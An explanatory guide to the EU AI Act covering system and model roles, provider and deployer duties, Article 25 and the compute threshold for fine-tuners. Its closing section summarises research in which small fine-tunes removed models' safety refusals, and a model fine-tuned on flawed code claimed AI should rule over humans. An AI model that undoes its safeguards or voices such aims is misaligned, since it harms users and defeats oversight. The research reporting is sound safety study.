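# What the EU AI Act requires of companies that offer general-purpose AI to the public: fine-tuning, guardrails, adversarial testing and notice-and-action

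## What does the AI Act regulate, and whom does it bind?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028. Much like EU product-safety law, it sets requirements for companies that put AI products on the EU market, based on what each product is for, and authorities can step in when companies don't meet them. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the strictest rules, relaxed a few others, and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

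Many companies now offer the public AI products built on models they did not train. A hypothetical online clothes retailer, for example, has a chat assistant on its website that answers questions about sizes and returns, and a try-on function that uses a customer's photograph to show them wearing a coat they are thinking of buying. Both features run on an AI model that another company trained. The retailer pays for access to that model and has built the rest itself.

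### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for the model and for the product around it. An AI model is the trained network, in practice a very large set of numbers (parameters, or weights) and the design that determines how to compute with them. An AI system is the working product, such as a chatbot with its interface, instructions and filters. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The retailer's assistant clearly meets this definition.

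The Act has no matching definition of "AI model". It defines only the general-purpose AI model, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many different systems. Only recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, explains how models relate to systems in general. A model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf over several steps. Agents usually have some kind of interface, so they are usually systems with a general-purpose model inside. If the retailer's assistant started to place orders by itself, it would stay under the same rules.

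The boundary between model and system is less settled than the recital suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 for models, and they criticise the Commission's guidelines for model providers for not clearly defining a model. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture, and treating everything else as part of the system.

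That proposal has no legal force, but it is a usable test. Under it, most of the retailer's work belongs to the system, including the standing instructions that tell the assistant to stick to clothes (the system prompt), the catalogue in which it looks up products, and the setting that controls how varied its wording is. But if the retailer fine-tunes the model by training it further on old customer-service chats, it alters the model itself, because this either changes the existing parameters or adds a small set of new ones that work with them.

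Filters are hard to classify. Sun and colleagues allow that a filter with trained parameters might count as part of an AI model, but later in the same paper they class filters as system components. The later classification seems better for a company in the retailer's position. A filter checks the main model's inputs or outputs without changing the model, so a trained filter is probably best understood as a second, smaller model inside the same system.

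The boundary can matter a good deal when something goes wrong. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of a chat app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the app's makers rather than the underlying model because components of the app had drawn out the obscene replies. The court applied Chinese criminal law, so the case is no guide to the outcome under EU law. But an EU authority investigating the retailer's assistant would face the same factual question of which part of the product caused the output.

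### The layers of rules

The Act regulates AI systems in layers, according to their intended purpose. It bans some practices outright, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. Since the 2026 amendment, there are nine such practices, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. The next layer is high-risk systems, which include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers of these systems have the most demanding obligations: risk management, documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment before the system goes on the market. Article 50 sets lighter transparency rules for chatbots and systems that generate content. People must be told that they are talking to an AI, and generated output must carry a machine-readable mark.

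Most systems fall into none of these layers, but Article 4 requires the providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the amendment, they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. This duty is missing from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, according to which companies can develop and use such systems without additional legal obligations.

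The retailer's two features belong mainly to the transparency layer, since selling clothes is not on the high-risk list. But if the retailer used the same model, unchanged, to rank applicants for warehouse jobs or to judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, those systems would very likely be high-risk. The try-on function is also closer to the new bans than a clothes shop might expect. In recital 12 of the amendment, the legislature gave try-on applications as an example of what remains lawful so long as the images expose no intimate parts or the person shown has explicitly consented. Those conditions are especially relevant to a shop that sells swimwear and accepts photographs of anybody.

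The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the model is used for. Providers must keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models can be exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act classifies the most advanced models as having systemic risk, meaning that they could do damage on a very large scale, for instance by enabling a major cyberattack. It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents,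 and keep the models and their infrastructure secure.

So under the model rules, the retailer is normally entitled to information from the developer and does not take over the developer's duties merely by building on the model. Whether fine-tuning can change that is a separate question.

### Which texts bind

Official documents about the Act differ a lot in legal force. Only the articles and annexes of a regulation bind directly, and they apply in every member state without national legislation. The recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gave its reasons, do not bind on their own. Authorities and courts still use them to interpret the articles, as an independent information site notes in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

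The explanation that a model needs something like an interface to become a system is in a recital, and so is the amendment's list of example safeguards against abusive images, which includes filters and a procedure for reporting misuse. The binding article requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards but lists none of these techniques. Anyone who tells the retailer that the law prescribes a filter is relying on a recital, which is not binding.

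Commission guidelines rank below both. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act and, where the Commission is the enforcer, how it intends to enforce it. *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) goes well beyond the wording of the article by treating quantum computers, and even biological systems that can compute, as "machine-based". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's survey, lists further guidelines on the banned practices, on general-purpose models and on transparency, the last from 20 July 2026. It lists the guidelines on classifying high-risk systems only as a draft. None of the guidelines binds a court, but a company that ignores them takes a risk, because Article 99 requires member states to take them into account when applying penalties.

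Codes of practice are voluntary. The best known is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for model providers. A provider that signs it can cite it as evidence of compliance. But the legislature wrote in recital 41 of the amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, the legal benefit of following an official European technical standard. The Commission may replace the code on marking AI-generated content with binding common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

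The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the final interpretation of the Act's articles. It can review decisions of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, and it may cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines on operators of those systems. Until the Court rules on a disputed article, a company has only its own interpretation and the Commission's to guide it.

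### The dates

Under the original plan, nearly all of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2026, with one group of high-risk rules following a year later. The legislature moved the high-risk dates because the standards that companies were supposed to use for high-risk systems came late, as did many national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current schedule.

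| Date | What begins | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty and the first eight bans | Date unchanged; literacy duty relaxed in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk; EU and national supervisory structures | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and most other provisions; enforcement of the rules on models, bans, transparency and literacy | High-risk rules no longer begin here |
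| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | Bans are new; older systems got four extra months for marking |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

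The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that generative systems released on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply with the marking requirement immediately; only earlier ones got extra time. If the retailer's try-on function had come out in June, its provider would have had until December. On 2 December 2026, Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the bans had started and the grace period had ended. The retailer now has no later starting date unless it also runs something high-risk.

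Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the timeline kept by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Until then, a retailer that built on an older model may find the developer's documentation thin. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design, though systems meant for public authorities have a 2030 deadline.

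### Whom the Act binds

The AI Act can bind companies outside the EU. Article 2, in the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, covers deployers in the EU and providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. The Act can therefore apply to a model developer in California or a London retailer with customers in France.

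The Act excludes military and national-security uses, systems made solely for scientific research, and development work before a product reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. These exclusions mostly do not help companies that offer AI to the public. Free and open-source systems are also exempt unless they fall under the bans, the high-risk rules or the transparency rules in Article 50, so the retailer could not avoid the transparency rules by publishing its chatbot's code. Data protection and consumer law continue to apply alongside the Act, as does the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries and platforms, to the extent that it covers a service of this kind.

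The chain in the example therefore has three links. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model and is responsible for it. The customer, at the other end, tries on a coat for private reasons and has no duties under the Act, because it exempts personal, non-professional use.

The retailer in the middle is harder to classify. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that develops a tool for screening CVs and a bank that uses it, where the two roles belong to different companies. The retailer put its assistant together, gave it the shop's name and now runs it every day. In everyday speech it "deploys" a chatbot, but a lawyer who checks only the duties of deployers may well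 miss those that apply to the retailer as a provider.

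## Is a company that offers a chatbot to the public a deployer or a provider?

A company that offers a chatbot to the public is usually both. If it builds the chatbot on somebody else's model and offers it under its own name, it is the provider of an AI system. It is normally also the deployer, because it runs the chatbot in its own business.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) assign the Article 50 duties by role. The provider is responsible for the notice to users and the machine-readable mark, while the deployer has duties such as labelling deepfakes. The Commission counts virtual try-on among the tools that do not converse with people, so only the retailer's chat assistant needs the notice. The try-on pictures need the mark.

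The new ban on abusive sexual images also applies differently to providers and deployers. According to recital 12 of the 2026 amendment, a provider can break the ban by releasing a system without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make them. A retailer that wrongly thought it was only a deployer might put its try-on function online without safeguards, believing this was lawful.

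### What makes a company a provider

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines both terms. Under point 3, a company is a provider if it develops an AI product and supplies it "under its own name or trademark", even if the product is free.

The Act does not define "develops". The best argument that the retailer's work qualifies is that the retailer added the components that turn the model into a system: the chat window, the standing instructions and the link to the catalogue. The model's developer may not even know the retailer exists, so it is hard to call it the developer of the retailer's assistant. Even a product that adds very little to the model probably qualifies, because recital 97 gives a user interface as an example of such a component.

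The phrase "has developed" covers a company that pays others to do the work. If a retailer hires a software agency and launches the result as its own assistant, the retailer is the provider. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, asks how much control a client needs to count as the provider in this way, which the definition does not specify. The European Commission has addressed the phrase only for models. It considers case by case under whose authority the training took place, taking contracts into account. This offers little guidance for a shop that ordered its chatbot by selecting options on a supplier's form.

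"Placing on the market" means supplying a system for the first time for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or for the company's own use. The retailer could be seen as supplying its assistant to customers or as using the assistant itself to serve them, but the result is the same. The European Commission's examples of providers include both a company that offers consumers a chatbot under its own name and an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its name for its own use.

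Fabiano treats the name as decisive, so whoever presents itself to the public as the source of the system is the provider, regardless of who wrote the code. That is right for commissioned work but goes too far as a general rule, because the definition requires development as well as a name.

Point 68 adds the term "downstream provider" for the provider of an AI system with a model built into it. The model may be the company's own or come from another firm under a contract. The retailer is therefore a downstream provider, and so is a model developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model. The term matters mainly because a model's developer owes documentation to downstream providers. Very extensive fine-tuning might also make the retailer the provider of the model itself.

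Point 66 defines a "general-purpose AI system" as a system based on a general-purpose model that can serve a variety of purposes, both in direct use and as part of other systems. Because the definition concerns what a system can do, an instruction to talk only about clothes may not be enough to exclude the retailer's assistant if it will still write a customer's job application on request. But the assistant is hardly suitable for building into other products, so it probably falls outside the definition. The definition does cover the chatbots that the large AI companies sell to the general public.

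### What makes a company a deployer

Whether a company is a deployer depends mainly on the words "under its authority" in point 4. The European Commission understands authority as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. This does not require technical control, so a shop that decides to have a bought chat program answer questions about returns has authority over the program even if it cannot see how the program works. A company that orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI does not have authority over any AI system the agency uses.

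The Commission accepts that one company can be both provider and deployer of the same system. The retailer's own assistant is a good example, since the shop both built it and decides what it is for. An open-ended public chatbot is harder to classify because each user chooses its purpose. On the Commission's reading of "authority", the company behind such a chatbot may be only its provider.

### Five cases

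The table gives the retailer's role in five common arrangements. An answer counts as settled where the Act's wording and the Commission's guidance agree, though the Court of Justice could still decide otherwise.

| Arrangement | The retailer | Others | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant built on a model's API (a connection through which software sends requests to the model) | Provider of the system, normally also deployer | Model developer: provider of the model | Settled |
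| Another firm's chat widget, under that firm's brand | Deployer | Widget firm: provider | Settled if the retailer leaves the widget as it is |
| The same widget under the shop's name | Deployer; on a broader reading also provider | Widget firm: provider | Disputed |
| Staff use a bought chatbot | Deployer | Chatbot firm: provider; employees: no separate role | Settled for ordinary office work |
| A customer uses the retailer's own product at home | Provider, as in the API case | Customer: no duties | Settled, except near the edge of business use |

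The retailer's chatbot is **a product built on an API**. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, uses a customer-facing chatbot as its example of integrating a model without materially modifying it. The European Commission writes that a company which integrates a model into its own system "may face obligations" under the rules on systems. It seems to say "may" because the duties depend on what the system does, not because the company's role is in doubt.

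The European Commission's guidelines on transparency describe business customers who fit a finished system into their existing processes without modifications or additional components. A retailer that pastes a supplier's chat widget into its website does this. Entering opening hours on the supplier's settings page probably doesn't modify the system either. Training the widget on the shop's old customer chats would, because the Commission gives new training data as an example of a modification. A company that modifies an existing system and then puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, while the supplier stays responsible for the original.

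Suppose the retailer changes only the widget's name, to "Clara from the shop". Under Article 25, a company that rebrands a system becomes its provider only if the system is high-risk. The article has no rule for other systems, so the general definition of a provider applies.

On the narrower reading, the retailer does not become a provider just by rebranding the widget. The retailer neither developed the widget nor had it developed, and the supplier had already placed it on the market under the supplier's own name. The special rule for high-risk systems would also be largely unnecessary if a new label always made a company the provider.

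There is some support for a broader view of who counts as a provider. The Commission's main example of a provider is a company that offers a chatbot under its own name, and the Commission does not mention who developed the chatbot. A generous reading of "has developed" could also cover a widget that the supplier adapted to the shop's order. Fabiano lists rebranding as a way to become the provider of any AI system, but leaves out the article's limit to high-risk systems, so the paper is weak support for the broader view.

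The narrower reading seems better. It still protects customers, because the widget firm remains the provider and has to build the AI notice into the product. The retailer would be in a much weaker position if it removed that notice along with the old name, since this arguably modifies the system.

The Commission has not answered this question directly. *Article 96* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires it to write guidelines on Article 25, which it was still preparing in May 2026. The guidelines may not help much here, because Article 25(1) covers only high-risk systems.

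If a retailer buys chatbot licences for its office staff, the retailer is the deployer. Employees who follow its instructions are not separate deployers, and the retailer remains the deployer when freelancers operate the system on its behalf. The European Commission says that such an employer is not the provider of the underlying model and need not check whether the model complies with the Act. The retailer's role can change if its personnel department starts using the chatbot to assess people.

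The European Commission excludes from the private-use exemption any activity that regularly brings a person an economic benefit or is otherwise part of a trade, business or freelance occupation. This resolves most of the doubt Fabiano raised about freelancers and small business owners. A customer who regularly resells clothes and uses the try-on pictures in the listings is acting professionally, while one who sells a single unwanted coat probably is not. The exemption covers only the customer, so the retailer keeps its duties as provider in either case.

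### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

A company can also become the provider of a system that another firm built and sold. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen, and each brings the full set of duties for providers of high-risk systems.

The simplest route is rebranding. If the retailer buys a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants and puts its own name on it, the retailer becomes the provider. The two firms may use a contract to divide the obligations differently, an option the article mentions only for this route.

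A company also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, the formal check against the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

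*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later also uses the system to decide on internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

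Smaller changes are much harder to classify, such as using the system for every job the company advertises, retraining it regularly on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's own settings page. Schnurr leaves these cases open because the answer depends so much on what the original assessment covered. A vendor that writes its assessment broadly leaves its customers more room for later changes, so a buyer would benefit from reading it before adjusting anything.

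This test does not work for the shop assistant because nobody had to put it through a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to measure a change against. For systems like this, the remaining route, a change of purpose, is the important one.

### How a general-purpose chatbot becomes high-risk

Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, becomes its provider if the change makes the system high-risk. This applies even if the software stays the same. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because Annex III lists recruitment.

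It is less obvious who decides what a general-purpose system is for. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use intended by the provider, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user chooses the specific use. This fits the way people work with chatbots but is hard to reconcile with the Article's definition.

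Based on the wording of the Act, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) conclude that a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for practically everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its purpose then includes those uses. A sentence in the terms of service excluding them is not enough if the advertising suggests the opposite. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, another law firm's commentary, warns sellers of workplace assistants that such exclusions will not protect them unless they enforce them in practice. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

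If the draft is right, the retailer's role depends partly on the vendor's marketing. If the vendor clearly rules out recruitment in all its materials and the retailer uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the retailer has changed the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider. But if the vendor advertised the chatbot for any office task and excluded nothing, recruitment was already one of its purposes. The vendor was therefore already the provider of a high-risk system, and a retailer that merely uses it remains a deployer. The Commission does not say this explicitly, but it seems to follow from the draft and Article 25 together.

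Ordinary office use can also make it hard to tell whether a system's purpose has changed. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department still ranks applicants by hand, but some employees use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. It is unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to count as a change of purpose. Schnurr raises the same doubt about university teachers who have an assistant draft exam questions and model answers but grade the students' work themselves.

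Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, against the Act's aim of proportionate rules. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold, but the worry is reasonable. If someone in personnel pastes a CV into an assistant the employer bought for writing emails, the employer is poorly placed to carry out the conformity assessment that a low threshold would require. A high threshold also has a drawback, because a chatbot's comparison of candidates can determine who gets an interview even when a person makes the final list.

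The rule is hardest to apply to AI agents. An agent with access to a company's files and software might start sorting job applications as a step in a broader task, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. Article 25(1)(c) applies when somebody modifies the system's purpose, but in this case perhaps nobody decided to do so. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it.

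### What the first provider owes the new one

When a company becomes the provider of a system under Article 25(1), the firm that first sold it is no longer the provider of that specific system. Article 25(2) still requires that firm to cooperate closely with the new provider and to give it the necessary information, as well as the technical access and other help it can reasonably expect, particularly for the conformity assessment.

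Schnurr, writing before the amendment appeared in the Official Journal, criticised the open scope of this duty. The amended text is more specific. Where relevant, the first provider must now:

- make available technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the high-risk provider's obligations;
- inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

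The paragraph sets no deadlines and does not specify who pays. Article 25(5) also protects trade secrets and intellectual property, so a reluctant vendor has grounds to dispute how much it must hand over.

A vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The retailer with the recruiting tool would then be responsible for the conformity assessment of a system it did not build, with no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it would need. It should either get the vendor's agreement first or choose a product meant for recruitment.

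Schnurr points out that the Act does not specify what form such a restriction should take, or whether the vendor must back it with technical measures. The exclusion's wording, "this paragraph shall not apply", also covers the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. On a literal reading, a vendor that forbids high-risk use would escape the duty to cooperate but remain a provider of the altered system. The legislature can hardly have wanted that, and the rest of the sentence mentions only the duty to cooperate and to hand over documentation.

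A vendor that validly forbids high-risk use may still have obligations. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. It does not exempt vendors that forbid high-risk use. Schnurr considers it unclear whether such a vendor still owes assistance when its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. The vendor may not know this has happened, because the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

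If the retailer builds its recruiting tool directly on a model instead of a finished chatbot, it has developed a new system and is the provider under the ordinary definition, regardless of Article 25(1). The system then has no first provider who must cooperate under Article 25(2), so the retailer has to rely on its written agreement with the model's developer and on the documentation that developers owe to downstream providers. The exemption in Article 25(4) for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Formally, even the developer of a freely downloadable model therefore needs a written agreement with the retailer, although the two may never have been in contact.

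## When does fine-tuning make a company responsible for the model?

Under the European Commission's current approach, a company becomes responsible for a general-purpose model if it changes the model significantly. The Commission expects such changes to come mostly from very large amounts of further training. The retailer's fine-tuning would be tens of thousands of times too small to qualify.

According to Recital 97 of the Act, companies can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Under Recital 109, a company that does this should have duties only for its own changes. No article specifies how much a model has to change before it counts as new, so the threshold comes from guidelines.

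### The one-third rule

The European Commission addressed the gap in July 2025, shortly before the rules for models took effect. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

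A company often doesn't know how much compute the developer used. If it can't be expected to know and can't estimate the amount, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, because the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP. The fixed thresholds are usually stricter than a third of the compute actually used, since most models with systemic risk took more than 10^25 FLOP and most other general-purpose models took more than 10^23. A company planning a very large fine-tune would therefore benefit from finding out the original figure.

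On its question-and-answer page about the guidelines, the European Commission presents the one-third compute threshold as the rule, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed it. In the guidelines, however, the threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly, and the Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases. A much smaller fine-tune could therefore count in theory, and the Court of Justice could draw the line elsewhere.

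The one-third rule appears to still stand, although it is unclear whether the Commission has revised its guidelines since 2025. On 1 May 2026, the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but the second date is probably a slip for 18 July 2025. The update also gives the same 10^23 threshold and mentions no new rule for modifiers.

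### The arithmetic

For large language models of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission gives a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of calculations for each parameter and each token. About two process the text, and about four work out how to adjust the model.

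Suppose the retailer's assistant runs on a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The retailer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of old customer-service chats, or about 100,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each.

| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| One-third line | 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
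| Substitute line, if the original figure is unknown | 10^23 ÷ 3 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| The retailer's fine-tune | 6 × 70 billion × 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 |

The one-third threshold is fifty thousand times the compute the retailer used for fine-tuning. Even the substitute threshold, if it applied, would be almost 800 times that amount. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, another law firm's commentary, describes a much lower threshold in the Commission's earlier draft, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for every model, but the retailer would have been well below that too.

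Because the model has the same number of parameters before and after fine-tuning, the rule amounts to comparing how much text was used in training. To reach the threshold, the retailer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. Each pass over the same text counts, so training on the chats three times would triple the retailer's figure but still leave it far below the threshold. At that distance, the estimate doesn't need to be very precise, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. Many companies fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, which takes somewhat less compute than the formula suggests.

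The formula doesn't suit the image model behind the try-on function. In such cases, the Commission calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of its examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or about 10^23 FLOP. If the retailer fine-tuned this model on eight of the same chips for ten hours, it would use 80 chip-hours, far below the threshold of about 67,000.

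For ordinary general-purpose models, only the compute that directly updates the parameters counts towards the total. For models with systemic risk, a company must also include the compute it uses to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples it later discards. If the retailer used a chatbot to write a million imaginary customer conversations as training data, the compute used to write them would count only for a model with systemic risk. Compute used to test the finished model doesn't count for either class.

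Few companies come near the one-third threshold. Those most likely to reach it continue a model's basic training on a very large scale, for instance to make it fluent in languages it handles badly. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

### Who did the modifying?

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, points out that anything the developer does to its own model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. This includes work that others do on the developer's behalf.

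A retailer that fine-tunes a model through the developer's API may not count as the company that modified it. The retailer uploads its chats and pays for the training, but the training runs on the developer's computers, and the retailer may never hold a copy of the resulting weights. The European Commission says in a footnote that it decides case by case who modified the model in such an arrangement, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning cannot make the retailer the provider of the model, however large the fine-tune. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own servers cannot argue that the developer made the modification.

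A company whose fine-tuning makes it responsible for a model is still responsible if it keeps the modified model private. The Commission considers a model to be on the market once the public can use it through a chatbot on a website, even if nobody can download or license the model separately.

A company can also become the provider of a model without fine-tuning it. Some developers release a model outside the EU and clearly exclude its distribution and use in the EU. If the retailer builds its assistant on such a model and offers it to customers in France, the Commission considers the retailer the provider of the model. Because the retailer has not modified the model, its duties can't be limited to a modification, and it would presumably have to document training that it did not do and cannot inspect. For a retailer choosing a model, a licence that excludes the EU is probably a bigger concern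 than the one-third rule.

### What a company over the line must do

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties cover only the modification. The company must:

- document its changes, for the AI Office and for anybody who builds a system on the modified model;
- adopt a copyright policy for the data it used;
- publish a summary of that data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

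The limit rests on recital 109 and the Commission's guidelines, because the articles contain no separate, lighter set of duties for modifiers. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), Endal, Vcric and colleagues, who advise or work for companies that build on AI, consider these obligations manageable and note that most companies need such records for other reasons. However, they point out that developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, so a company that makes a large modification before then may have to supplement documentation that does not exist yet.

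A company's duties are much heavier if the model it modifies has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include the estimated compute and how the company calculated it. The company then has all the usual duties for models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing, and the Commission does not limit them to the modification.

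The company can argue in its notification that the modified model is no longer among the most advanced, for example by citing benchmark results. It cannot avoid the classification on the basis of safeguards it has added, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

Very few companies could end up in this position. A model with systemic risk has usually taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the modification would usually have to use more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over half the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. If the original took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification alone would exceed the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A company with that much computing power could train a very capable model of its own.

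### What a small fine-tune can change

A compute threshold is an imperfect test because a little training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and researchers have known for several years that further training can undo this.

The early evidence comes from models that are now long out of date. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model from Meta, then tested them with 330 harmful requests. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. In a test more relevant to a shop, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers with no harmful intent. The share of harmful responses then rose from under 1% to about 16% for the Llama model,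 and from about 5% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Later work found broader changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws it did not disclose. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers also trained one version on secure code and another on the same flawed code, but with the user requesting it for a security class. Neither showed a comparable effect, which suggests that the apparent bad intent in the examples mattered more than the code. An extended version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for the most affected models.

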